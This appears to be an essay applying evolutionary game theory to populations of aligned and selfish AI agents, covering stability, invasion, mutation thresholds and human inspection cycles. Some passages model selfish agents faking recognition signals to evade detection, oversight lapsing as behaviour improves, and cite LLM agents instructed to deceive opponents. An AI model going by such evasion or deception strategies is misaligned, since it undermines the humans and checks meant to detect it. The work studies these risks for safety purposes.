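The equal mixture is not an ESS, because a type 1 mutant can invade it. Against the mixture, the mutant earns 2/3, the same as the incumbents. The tie is broken by how each does against type 1, where the mutant earns 0 and the incumbents average −4/3. A population of only type 1 is an ESS, because every other type earns less than 0 against it. Chen, Yi and Ma (2026) note in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* that some populations in this game converge to the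 mixture, while others move to the boundary, where at least one type is extinct.

After a small influx of type 1, type 2 does worst and declines. But type 1 does well against type 2 and badly against type 3, which has meanwhile become slightly more common. Type 1 therefore loses its advantage, and the population spirals back to the equal mixture. Let a and b be the amounts by which the shares of types 1 and 2 differ from one third. The relative entropy falls at the rate 8b² − 5a², so it rises whenever the deviation is mostly in type 1. Near the mixture, it falls more than it rises over each turn of the spiral.

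The ESS test fails here because it allows for agents that the three-type population does not contain. Suppose every incumbent plays all three strategies with equal probability, and a few pure type 1 agents arrive. No incumbent specialises in type 2, so selection cannot reduce type 2 separately, and type 1 takes over from any starting share. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem by Ross Cressman that a strategy is an ESS if and only if the population's average behaviour returns to it from nearby for every set of types, pure or mixed, that can be combined to yield that strategy. This is another reason to prefer the ESS test for AI agents, since one set of instructions can easily produce varied behaviour.

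### Cycles and overshoot

Some populations never settle into fixed shares. Chen and colleagues work out three cases of Rock–Paper–Scissors, where a loss has payoff −1 and a win has payoff a. If a is above 1, the population spirals in to equal shares, which are then an ESS. If a is exactly 1, it circles forever on a closed loop along which the product of the three shares is constant. If a is below 1, it spirals outwards, and each type in turn nearly takes over before the next displaces it. The equal mixture is the only Nash equilibrium in all three cases, so we can't use it to predict where the population goes when a is below 1.

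Taylor and Jonker believed that one of their three-type games had a closed loop that attracted nearby paths, but Hofbauer proved in 1981 that no three-type game has one. Games with four types can have such loops, and Hofbauer and Sigmund mention simulations that behave chaotically.

When shares cycle, it also matters whether agents reproduce continuously or in generations. Taylor and Jonker considered Rock–Paper–Scissors with a win worth 1 and a small penalty ε for a draw. Equal shares are an ESS, and the replicator equation leads back to them. But if each agent leaves a number of offspring equal to 1 plus its payoff, and all agents are replaced at once, the equilibrium is not asymptotically stable for small ε. The population moves for a whole generation in the direction set by the payoffs at its start. Because the shares circle the equilibrium, a straight step in that direction can end farther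 from it. With ε = 0.1, a small deviation shrinks by about 3% per unit of time under the replicator equation but grows by nearly 14% per generation in the discrete version.

The overshoot stops if selection is weak enough in each generation. In the same example, the equilibrium becomes stable once every agent has a baseline of about five offspring, regardless of how it does in the game. An operator who replaced a whole population of agents at once, based on their recent results, would take the largest possible steps. Replacing a few at a time would make the population follow the replicator equation more closely.

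### Two populations

So far every agent has been in the same position, but humans and AI agents have different positions. *Evolutionary Games in Economics* (Friedman, 1991) uses the example of buyers and sellers, who also have different positions. Each buyer either inspects the goods or doesn't, and each seller is either honest or cheats. The first number in each cell is the buyer's payoff.

| | Seller honest | Seller cheats |
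|---|---|---|
| Buyer inspects | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Buyer doesn't inspect | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |

If p is the share of buyers who inspect and q the share of sellers who are honest, applying the replicator equation to each population gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

At the only Nash equilibrium, half the buyers inspect and half the sellers are honest (p = q = ½), and the populations circle around this point. The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant, so the starting shares determine the size of the loop. If half the buyers inspect and 90% of sellers are honest at the start, inspection declines because it rarely finds anything. Cheating then spreads until only 10% of sellers are honest, inspection recovers, and honesty climbs back to 90%. If human oversight of AI agents had payoffs like these, good behaviour would lead people to inspect less, which would cause bad behaviour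 to spread again.

The ESS test doesn't help with this equilibrium because its tie-break depends on how a mutant does against its own kind, and a mutant seller never meets another seller. *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (Sandholm, 2010) cites a result by Reinhard Selten that, when payoffs depend only on the other population, only strict equilibria satisfy the usual forms of the ESS condition. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that, under the replicator equation, a rest point in such games is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. A mixed arrangement, such as one in which humans check some of the agents' work and some of the agents cheat, therefore meets neither condition.

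In *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) looked for a better, broader definition of an ESS by comparing three versions. These require incumbents to outperform mutants in both populations, in the sum of the two populations' payoffs, or in at least one population. All three accept strict equilibria, but only the third accepts any mixed ones. These include the centre of Friedman's loop, provided mutants appear in both populations at once. Under the replicator equation, however, populations that start near such a mixed equilibrium circle it without converging, so the third definition doesn't guarantee the convergence that made an ESS useful.

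An effect within one population does change the outcome. Friedman suggests that widespread inspection might tie up sellers and so leave other buyers worse off. If the advantage of inspecting falls even slightly as inspection becomes more common, the loop becomes a spiral, and both populations settle at a mixed state. For oversight of AI agents, it would therefore matter whether human inspectors get in each other's way.

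### Imitation and learning

The replicator equation can also describe imitation, without births or deaths. Suppose that each agent occasionally looks at another agent chosen at random and, if the other's payoff is higher, copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. For any pair of types i and j, the net flow from j to i is then proportional to xᵢxⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ). Summing over all j gives xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), as in the replicator equation. Changing the imitation rule can change the outcome. If agents always copy anyone who is doing better, however small the difference, a strategy spreads when its payoff is above the median instead of the mean. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in two-population games of the buyer–seller kind, the central equilibrium becomes stable if each imitator observes two or more individuals instead of one.

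Trial-and-error learning inside a single agent can follow the same equation. Let xᵢ now be the probability that the agent chooses action i. After each choice, the agent receives a payoff u between 0 and 1, raises the probability of the chosen action by αu(1 − xᵢ), and scales down the other probabilities so that they all still sum to 1. The expected change in xᵢ is αxᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), where fᵢ is the action's average payoff. When the step size α is small, random variation averages out and the probabilities follow the replicator equation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats evolutionary dynamics in general as the limit of learning as the learning rate approaches zero.

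Policy-gradient methods, a common way to train neural networks by reward, follow a closely related equation. They adjust numerical scores, which an exponential formula called softmax converts into action probabilities. With two actions and exact gradients, the probability x of one action changes in the same direction as under the replicator equation, but the speed is multiplied by 2x(1 − x). When x is 1%, the change is about fifty times slower. A learner of this kind will therefore be slow to resume a behavior it has almost stopped, even if that behavior has begun to bring more reward.

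### How far the ESS result extends

Since real agents may follow none of these rules exactly, it would be useful to know whether an ESS attracts under other rules too. Friedman considered every process in which fitter strategies gain on less fit ones, and found that in general being an ESS is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability. Sandholm obtained a more encouraging answer by looking at particular families of rules. He proved that a regular ESS is asymptotically stable when agents

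- compare their own payoff with that of a randomly chosen alternative,
- compare the alternative's payoff with the population's average, or
- switch to whichever strategy is currently best.

An earlier theorem by Cressman covers rules based on imitation, apart from degenerate cases. Sandholm left open whether the result extends to an ESS that is not regular, except in two-strategy games, where he says elementary arguments are enough.

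Agents that follow any of Sandholm's three kinds of rule, unlike agents that imitate, can adopt a strategy that nobody is using. Aligned behaviour could therefore reappear after dying out. But in an all-selfish population with closed trade, no agent would have a reason to adopt it, because an aligned agent would find no partners.

In the closed-trade game, all these rules share the divide at 1/(2 − s), since each moves agents towards whichever type is doing better, but they differ in speed. If agents revise at random times and always choose the better type, then once the aligned share is above the divide, the selfish share shrinks by the factor e^(−t) over time t. A population that starts 53% aligned then takes 4% longer to reach 99% than one that starts at 60%, whereas under the replicator equation it takes 85% longer. The size of the basin is therefore a safer prediction than the time a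 population takes to cross it.

None of these rules moves a population from below the divide to above it, so an aligned population must have started above it or been pushed there, presumably by the people who built it. Whether it stays there depends on the size and timing of the shocks it meets. When s = 0.5, the divide is at 66.7%. A faulty update that turns a fifth of the aligned agents selfish lowers the aligned share from 100% to 80%, and the share then begins to recover. A second such update takes the population below the divide only if the share has not yet reached 83.3%, which takes about one unit of time under the replicator equation. If the second update comes later, the population recovers from both.

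## Invasion by way of neutral variants and imitators

In the closed-trade game with s = 0.1, the invasion barrier of 47% applies only while every agent is either aligned or selfish. A third type might do exactly as well as the aligned agents and spread by chance until the population can no longer repel selfish agents. This two-step takeover is called an *indirect invasion*, and the best-studied example comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

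### How tit-for-tat loses its protection

In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. The strategy called *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The total payoffs over ten rounds are as follows.

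| Payoff to | Against tit-for-tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |

If players could count the rounds, a player that copied tit-for-tat but defected in the tenth round would earn 32 against tit-for-tat. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that the same reasoning then applies to the ninth round, the eighth and so on, until only constant defection is an equilibrium. We can avoid this by assuming a 90% chance of another round after each one. The game then lasts ten rounds on average, and the average payoffs are the same as those in the table.

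In a mixture of tit-for-tat players and defectors, the defectors do worse unless they make up more than 16/17 of the population, or 94%. But a player that always cooperates does as well as everyone else in a tit-for-tat population, because the two strategies behave identically when nobody defects. The share of these players changes only by *neutral drift*, which is the accumulated effect of chance differences in how many copies individuals leave. If each generation of N players is a random draw from the one before, a neutral variant's share c typically changes by √(c(1 − c)/N) per generation. For c = 20%, that is 4 percentage points when N is 100 and 0.4 points when N is 10,000.

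Against a mixture of tit-for-tat and a share c of unconditional cooperators, a rare defector averages 14(1 − c) + 50c, which exceeds the cooperative payoff of 30 when c is above 4/9. A single unconditional cooperator that arises by mutation in a population of N starts with a share of 1/N. Drift leaves the expected share unchanged, so the variant has a chance of about 9/(4N) of reaching 4/9 before it dies out. In a population of 100 that is about 2%, and each new mutant adds another chance.

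A cooperative population can become easier to invade with little warning. When a quarter of the cooperative players cooperate unconditionally, defectors do worse than tit-for-tat unless they exceed 88% of the population. This threshold falls to 62% when 40% of the cooperative players are unconditional, and to zero at 44.4%. Someone who tested the population by adding a few defectors would see them disappear in the first two cases and might conclude that nothing had changed.

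A successful invasion doesn't always end in universal defection. Let u be the ratio of unconditional cooperators to tit-for-tat players, and v the ratio of defectors to tit-for-tat players. Dividing the replicator equations for u and v by each other gives dv/du = (16 − 20u − v)/(9u), and the solution is

v = 16 − 2u + Ku^(−1/9),

where K depends on the starting point. If a few defectors arrive when 60% of players are unconditional cooperators, defectors rise to about 21% of the population and then die out, leaving 26% unconditional cooperators. The defectors have destroyed the players they depended on, because an unconditional cooperator earns 0 against a defector while tit-for-tat earns 9. Defection takes over only if the unconditional share starts above 8/9. In a very large population, occasional defectors therefore help to preserve tit-for-tat, and the danger grows when none have appeared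 for a long time. In a small population, chance could also eliminate tit-for-tat while it is scarce.

### Lenient agents in the closed-trade game

Lenient aligned agents, which trade with anyone, can spread by drift, as unconditional cooperators do, because in an all-aligned population they have the same fitness as strict ones, 1 − s. A rare selfish agent can trade only with lenient agents, so its fitness equals their share of the population, and it can invade once that share exceeds 1 − s. This happens when strict agents fall below a share s of the population, which is 10% for s = 0.1 and half for s = 0.5.

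Here, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each incursion by selfish agents weakens the population's defence. Tit-for-tat benefits from retaliating because it gets 1 per round from a defector instead of 0. A strict agent loses a trade when it refuses a selfish partner, while a lenient agent would make that trade. Lenient agents therefore gain on strict ones whenever any selfish agents are present, even if the selfish agents are dying out. Once the strict share is below s, selfish agents are the fittest type and strict agents the least fit, so the population doesn't recover. Aligned agents could also refuse lenient partners, but that rule would have to be enforced too.

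### No secure strategy in the repeated game

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that every pure strategy, like tit-for-tat, fails the ESS test. They were disputing the political scientist Robert Axelrod's influential view that reciprocal cooperation passes it. According to Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, their proof applies when the chance of another round exceeds the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S), where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. If T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0 respectively, this threshold is one third. Brembs adds that Lorberbaum extended the proof to mixed strategies in 1994.

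The argument works even without drift. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, ties with tit-for-tat when the two meet. Suppose mutation maintains a few "suspicious" players, who defect in the first round and play tit-for-tat afterwards. Tit-for-tat falls into alternating retaliation with them and earns about 23.7 on average. Tit-for-two-tats doesn't retaliate against the first defection and earns 27, so selection favours it over tit-for-tat.

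Ties of this kind are harmless in some games and dangerous in others. In *Robustness against indirect invasions*, Van Veelen (2012) separated the two cases by asking whether a strategy's neutral mutants, including neutral mutants of those mutants, can allow a type with an advantage to invade. If they can't, the strategy and these mutants form a minimal evolutionarily stable set, and a disturbed population returns to this set under the replicator equation.

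In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, no strategy is robust in this sense. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that if the game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium, even constant defection, has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. Among constant defectors, suspicious tit-for-tat also defects in every round, so it can drift in. Once it exceeds about 10% of the population, a strategy that cooperates twice before copying its partner earns more than the defectors.

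To see whether populations follow these paths, García and van Veelen simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 players whose strategies were programs with no size limit, starting from constant defection. Cooperation rose, collapsed and rose again. Many earlier studies reported that cooperation had evolved, but their simulations were too short to show whether it would last. García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies would not end the cycles, and that the level of cooperation depends more on which mutations occur than on how sophisticated the strategies are.

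A strategy can be common without being stable. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005, *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*) found that a finite population playing the three strategies in the table cycles from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. Constant defection was the only strict Nash equilibrium, yet the population could spend almost all its time at tit-for-tat. García and Traulsen (2025, *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*) note that this model gives tit-for-tat a slightly lower payoff because it is more complex, so unconditional cooperators replace it by selection instead of drift. They also object that including two cooperative strategies but only one defecting strategy gives cooperation an unfair advantage. When they included every strategy that reacts to the partner's last move, the level of cooperation was modestly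 lower.

### Mistakes and small costs

One reply is that exact ties are artificial. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation tie because nobody ever defects, so the difference between them never shows. If players sometimes defect by mistake, every possible history of play occurs now and then. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) shows that a pure strategy can then be an ESS if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Constant defection meets this condition, and so does a modified version of tit-for-tat.

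Ordinary tit-for-tat does not benefit from mistakes. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek et al., 2016) explains that a single mistaken defection can set two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other for a long time. Unconditional cooperators avoid this, so selection now favours them, and defectors then spread too. Breaking a tie therefore helps only if it favours the type that provides the protection. In the closed-trade game, the occasional selfish agent breaks the tie in favour of lenient agents instead.

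A small payoff penalty for complexity also breaks ties, but it does not help cooperation. Van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, found that constant defection is then the only ESS with a uniform invasion barrier. If the penalty is small enough, populations still leave this and other equilibria through nearly neutral mutants. Infinitely many strategies in this game meet a weaker standard such as neutral stability, but that standard permits the drift that makes invasion possible.

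### Secret handshakes and false signals

Mutants can also enter a population by recognising each other. Suppose everyone in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma defects and earns 1. A mutant gives a signal that doesn't affect payoffs, cooperates with anyone who returns it and defects against everyone else. It earns 1 against the incumbents and 3 against its own kind, so selection favours it whatever its share of the population. Robson's *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990) called this the secret handshake. Its success in the Prisoner's Dilemma is temporary, because a later mutant can give the signal and defect. That mutant earns 5 against the cooperators, who earn 3 against each other, so it spreads until the signal no longer predicts cooperation.

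Robson's own result concerns games with several ESSs that have different payoffs. A mutant with a handshake can play the low-payoff ESS against the incumbents and the high-payoff one against its own kind, and so destroy the low-payoff ESS. An agent that fakes the handshake and then plays a different strategy gains nothing here, because the high-payoff strategy is a best response to itself.

In the closed-trade game, the aligned ESS is the one with the low payoff. Suppose a mutant treats ordinary partners as an aligned agent would but keeps all its output when it trades with another mutant. Aligned agents will accept this mutant if they see only how it treats them. When such mutants make up a share m of the population, their fitness is 1 − s + sm, compared with 1 − s for the aligned agents, so the invasion barrier is zero. The mutants spread very slowly at first because they seldom meet. With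 s = 0.1, they need about 1,000 units of time to grow from 1% of the population to half, but only about 100 to grow from 10% to half. Aligned agents can restore the original barrier of 47% if they find out how their partners treat others and refuse any that are selfish towards anyone.

A simpler mutant is selfish towards everyone and imitates whatever aligned agents use to recognise each other. If the imitation is perfect, the closed-trade game becomes the open-trade game and alignment loses its protection. Suppose instead that an aligned agent recognises an imitator with probability q in each encounter and never mistakes an aligned partner for an imitator. When imitators are rare, they earn 1 − q and aligned agents earn 1 − s, so selection removes the imitators if q is greater than s. The invasion barrier is (q − s)/(q(2 − s)).

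When agents give a tenth of their output to humans (s = 0.1), recognising half of the imitators gives a barrier of 42%, not much below the 47% for perfect recognition. Recognising one in five gives 26%, and recognising one in ten gives no protection. Agents that give little to humans can therefore resist imitators even with quite poor detection, but agents that give half their output must recognise more than half of the imitators.

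### Agents that read each other's programs

A signal is easy to copy because it need not be connected to later behaviour. The program that determines an agent's moves is better evidence of how the agent will behave, if other agents can read and understand it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with language models that played by submitting Python programs, each of which could read its opponent's code. They first gave models 239 programs written by people for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the experimenters scrambled all the names in the code, but these programs were not written to fool a reader.

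Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the model Kimi-K2 to run three kinds of agent. They instructed one kind to maximise its payoff without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, a second to use deception where this helped, and a third simply to maximise its payoff. Agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds, after seeing their opponent's previous program and the results. The researchers averaged the payoffs for each pairing over ten runs and used the replicator equation to calculate which kinds would spread.

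The outcome depended on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both the all-cooperative and the all-deceptive populations were stable, so which one emerged would depend on the starting mix. In the other game, the Coin Game, players move around a grid, earning 1 for collecting a coin of their own colour and losing 2 when their opponent takes one. The plain payoff-maximisers eliminated both the cooperative and the deceptive agents from every starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because strategies like tit-for-tat are easy to program, while the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time.

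Transparency may have contributed less to these results than one would expect from the design. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first submission and much less afterwards, when agents relied more on the history of play. Outside an experiment, agents might not see each other's code at all, and García and Traulsen doubt that the algorithms of commercial agents will become fully transparent.

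The calculation also allows for only three sets of instructions and no mutation. A fourth kind of agent might do exactly as well as the cooperative agents and let deceptive ones invade, just as unconditional cooperators let defectors invade. García and Traulsen warn that cooperation that evolves among the strategies in a model can break down when mutation produces a strategy outside the model. Stability is relative to the mutants that can arise, so a claim that an aligned population is stable has to specify those mutants.

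## Steady mutation and the share of aligned agents

The invasion test adds mutants once and then lets selection act on them. If agents copy themselves imperfectly, new mutants keep appearing, so selection never removes them all. Aligned agents can then last only as a majority, with some of their offspring continually mutating into agents that are not aligned.

The *replicator–mutator equation* adds these losses to the replicator equation. Let Qⱼᵢ be the probability that a copy of a type j agent has type i. Then

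dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼfⱼQⱼᵢ − xᵢf̄.

The sum counts all new agents of type i, whatever type their parents were, and the last term keeps the shares adding up to one. If copying is perfect, the equation becomes the replicator equation again.

A population with a single type is usually not a rest point of this equation, because copying produces some agents of other types, whose shares rise from zero. The population moves towards a mixture in which selection removes mutants as fast as copying produces them, which biologists call *mutation–selection balance*.

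### When alignment is an advantage

Suppose that aligned agents have fitness 1 and selfish agents 0.9, perhaps because customers prefer aligned agents. A fraction μ of aligned agents' copies turn selfish, and selfish agents copy themselves perfectly. Mean fitness is 0.9 + 0.1x, so

dx/dt = x[(1 − μ) − (0.9 + 0.1x)],

and the aligned share stops changing at x = (1 − μ − 0.9)/0.1.

With an error rate of μ = 0.02, the lasting aligned share is 80%. The selfish share of 20% is ten times the error rate because selection is slow, and each selfish mutant leaves selfish descendants before its line dies out. Halving the error rate or doubling the fitness advantage of alignment would halve the selfish share.

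With μ = 0.1, the lasting share is zero. An aligned agent still leaves more copies than a selfish one, but only 90% of them are aligned, so aligned and selfish agents produce copies of their own type at the same rate. At any higher error rate, the selfish agents take over. Harris describes the same competition for any finite number of types with constant fitness. Each generation, a matrix of fitnesses and copying probabilities multiplies the list of shares, and the population settles into the mixture given by the matrix's dominant eigenvector. Here the eigenvalues are 1 − μ and 0.9, and the outcome changes when 0.9 becomes the larger. Harris doubts that systems that design their own successors would settle into such a steady state.

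### The error threshold

The crossing point is an example of an *error threshold*. The idea goes back to the chemist Manfred Eigen's *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971), on how self-copying molecules could have led to life. According to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, Eigen described the threshold as a limit on how much information a genome can store at a given mutation rate.

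The same limit applies to a list of instructions. Suppose an agent stays aligned only if all L of its principles survive copying, and each has an independent chance e of being lost. The probability of a faithful copy is (1 − e)^L, which has to exceed 0.9 in the example above. If each principle has a 1% chance of being lost, the list can have at most 10 principles. With a 0.1% chance, it can have 105. A longer and more careful statement of the agent's duties to humans therefore needs more accurate copying, unless the principles overlap enough that one can make up for the loss of another.

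The threshold exists even in an infinitely large population, so it doesn't depend on chance, but it does depend on the mutants' fitness. Most studies assume that every mutant can still reproduce, which *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* calls unrealistic for genetic sequences. If selfish mutants could not reproduce, the lasting aligned share in the example would be 1 − μ and would reach zero only when every copy was faulty. Unfortunately, the assumption that mutants can reproduce fits alignment fairly well, because an agent that has lost its commitment to humans may still be good at finding customers.

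Mutation from selfish to aligned, called *back-mutation*, makes the threshold less sharp. If 1% of selfish agents' copies turn aligned, the aligned share at μ = 0.1 is 26% instead of zero, and it declines smoothly as μ rises further. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* notes that the threshold's position then depends on how it is defined, and places it where the fittest sequences make up half the total.

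### When alignment is a disadvantage

In the open-trade game, aligned agents have fitness 1 − s and selfish agents have fitness 1, so selection alone eliminates alignment, and one-way mutation from aligned to selfish makes it disappear sooner. Only back-mutation, from selfish to aligned, can sustain it.

| Aligned copies that turn selfish (s = 0.1) | Selfish copies that turn aligned | Lasting aligned share |
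|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 40% |

*Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) finds the same pattern in a game where players choose whether to contribute to a common fund. Without mutation, everyone ends up defecting. With mutation in both directions, there is a stable mixture with more defectors than cooperators, and more frequent mutation brings the mixture closer to an even split.

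The last row of the table is not a recommendation, because unreliable copying raises the aligned share to 40% by weakening selection and makes each aligned agent less dependable. The row also assumes that alignment is as easy to regain as to lose. Chassang calls this assumption optimistic but gives a reason, which would not apply to genes, to expect some back-mutation among agents built on language models. The models' training data include discussions of business ethics, charitable giving and brand reputation, so a model that rewrites an agent's instructions might reintroduce a concern for humans that the previous version had dropped. How often this would happen is an empirical question, and the entire lasting aligned share in the open-trade game depends on it.

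### Sudden collapse in the closed-trade game

Aligned agents in the closed-trade game need one another as trading partners, so each one that turns selfish also lowers the fitness of the rest. With one-way mutation, the aligned share is constant when the rate at which an aligned agent leaves aligned copies equals mean fitness:

(1 − s)(1 − μ)x = (1 − s)x² + (1 − x)².

Collecting terms gives

(2 − s)x² − [2 + (1 − s)(1 − μ)]x + 1 = 0.

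The larger solution is a stable share at which aligned agents are the majority. The smaller one is the share below which selfish agents take over. These solutions and limits are original calculations based on Chassang's fitness formulas.

| Aligned copies that turn selfish, μ (s = 0.5) | Lasting aligned share | Divide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 66.7% |
| 2% | 97.9% | 68.1% |
| 5% | 94.3% | 70.7% |
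| 8% | 89.6% | 74.4% |
| 10% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| 11% | none | none |

As μ rises, the majority shrinks and the divide moves up to meet it. They meet at x = 1/√(2 − s), when

μ = (√(2 − s) − 1)/(√(2 − s) + 1).

For s = 0.5, this limit is 5 − 2√6, or about 10.1%, and the aligned share at that point is still 82%. At any higher mutation rate, the only stable state is one where all agents are selfish. Greater generosity lowers the limit, as it did the invasion barrier, from about 16% for s = 0.1 to only 2.4% for s = 0.9.

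A population close to its limit would look healthy, since nine in ten agents are aligned when μ = 8%. But a faulty update that turned a fifth of the aligned agents selfish would reduce the aligned share to about 72%, which is below the divide. The same update would do no lasting harm if μ were 5%.

Even when the mutation rate is above the limit, the collapse takes a long time to become obvious. In an initially all-aligned population with s = 0.5 and a mutation rate of 11%, the aligned share takes about 41 units of time to fall to 70%, then only nine more to fall to 10%. For most of the first period it stays near 80%, where selection almost balances mutation. An operator who noticed the problem only after aligned agents had lost their majority could not fix it by making copying more accurate, because even with perfect copying the aligned share must be above 66.7% to recover.

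Back-mutation does little to prevent the collapse. If selfish agents turn aligned as often as the reverse, the mutation-rate limit for s = 0.5 rises only from 10.1% to about 11.5%, because an aligned majority contains few selfish agents to convert. Back-mutation has more effect after the collapse, when it keeps about 12% of agents aligned instead of none. By contrast, a selfish majority with s = 0.5 remains stable at every symmetric mutation rate up to 50%.

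Chassang's simulations of the full farming game offer one check on whether mutation rates of this size are realistic. In these simulations, a language model makes the agents' decisions, and each agent's principles initially require it to give humans at least half of its beer. In every round, each agent has a 25% chance that the model rewrites one of its principles from scratch. If the list has ten places and each is equally likely to be chosen, a given principle is rewritten in about 2.5% of rounds. All 100 farms are exposed to rewriting each round, but only 40 change hands, so this corresponds to a mutation rate of about 6% per copy. Including the two principles about whom to trade with would raise the rate to about 17%.

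These figures are rough, because a rewritten principle may still favour humans and the model also revises every agent's whole list each round. But they fall on either side of the 10.1% limit, so mutation alone could plausibly have undermined alignment in those simulations. Chassang chose a high mutation rate to speed up evolution and reduce the cost of the experiment.

### Which states survive rare mutation

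When mutation is rare, the aligned majority in the closed-trade game is only slightly below 100%. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2011) explain in *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics* that a result like this can be expected if small deviations from a rest point of the replicator equation grow or shrink exponentially in every direction. The replicator–mutator equation then has a nearby rest point with the same stability.

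The condition fails when types tie, because any mixture of them may then be a rest point. Bomze and Bürger (1995) found in *Stability by Mutation in Evolutionary Games* that mutation generally breaks up such a continuous range of neutrally stable states into isolated, asymptotically stable states. So mutation can determine where a population settles, even though it is random.

Izquierdo and Izquierdo show that a type which has almost vanished can affect the shares of the other types. In their example, types 1 and 2 get a payoff of 1 against themselves and each other, while type 3 does worse than both against every opponent. Mutants are equally likely to be of any type. Suppose an encounter between types 1 and 3 gives each a payoff of 0.99, and one between types 2 and 3 gives each 0.01. By their formula, type 1 then makes up 91% of the population in the limit of rare mutation. If the two payoffs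 are swapped, type 1's share is 9%. Type 3's share tends to zero in both cases.

Boylan (1990), in *Equilibria Resistant to Mutation*, asked which states survive every pattern of rare mutation. A state survives a pattern if the equation with that mutation has a rest point that approaches the state as the mutation rate tends to zero. Boylan proved that every ESS survives all patterns under the continuous replicator equation. A state fails to survive at least one pattern if it contains a *weakly dominated* strategy, which never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse.

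This is a problem for strict aligned agents in the closed-trade game, because lenient ones do as well until selfish agents appear and better afterwards. Boylan's theorem implies that some pattern of mutation prevents strictness from lasting, however low the mutation rate, and a short calculation shows which patterns do.

Suppose that every aligned agent's copy has a small probability m of turning selfish, that strict agents' copies turn lenient with the same probability, and that lenient agents' copies turn strict with probability km. Mutation now keeps a few selfish agents in the population at all times, which gives lenient agents a small but permanent advantage. If ℓ is the lenient share, it stays constant when

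k = (1 − ℓ)(1 − s)/(1 − s − ℓ) + (1 − ℓ)/ℓ.

The right-hand side is at least 1/(1 − s) + 2√(s/(1 − s)). If k is below this value, the lenient share keeps growing until selfish agents can invade. To prevent this, refusal must reappear more than 1.8 times as often as it is lost when s = 0.1, four times as often when s = 0.5, and 16 times as often when s = 0.9. If agents forget a rule more easily than they rediscover it, the protection fails in every case, and rarer mutation only delays the failure.

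The collapse limits in the previous table are thus best cases, because they assume that agents which stay aligned also keep refusing selfish partners.

In other cases, mutation stabilises a population. *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (2019) examines equilibria that populations approach only when mutation is present. A simple example uses Friedman's buyers and sellers, whose shares circled forever around an even split. Suppose a small mutation term pulls both populations towards that split at the rate M. Small deviations from the split then shrink by the factor e^(−Mt) over time t, and the loop becomes an inward spiral. With M = 0.01, a small deviation halves in about five and a half turns. Humans could damp the cycle of vigilance and neglect in a similar way by making some inspections at random, regardless of recent results.

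### Survival of the flattest

Copying errors also affect which kind of aligned agent does best. In the example with constant fitness, where selfish agents have fitness 0.9, aligned agents could have one of two designs. A lean design has fitness 1 but turns selfish in 8% of copies. A redundant design, with its commitments written in several places, turns selfish in only 2% of copies, but the redundancy lowers its fitness to 0.97. The lean design produces aligned copies at a rate of 0.92 and the redundant one at about 0.95, so the redundant design displaces the lean one despite being less fit. Aligned agents then make up 72% of the population, compared with 20% if they all had the lean design.

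Biologists call this effect *survival of the flattest*. They imagine each type as a point on a landscape whose height is fitness. On a narrow peak, most mutations lead sharply downhill, while on a plateau they make little difference. Harris gives a formula for a peak shaped like a bell curve in d traits, with normally distributed mutations. If r is the variance of the mutations divided by the square of the peak's width, a population on the peak grows in the long run at its maximum fitness multiplied by

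[2/(2 + r + √(r² + 4r))]^(d/2).

With ten traits and r = 0.01, the multiplier is 0.61. On a peak twice as wide it is 0.78, so the narrower peak has to be at least 28% higher for agents on it to outcompete those on the wider one.

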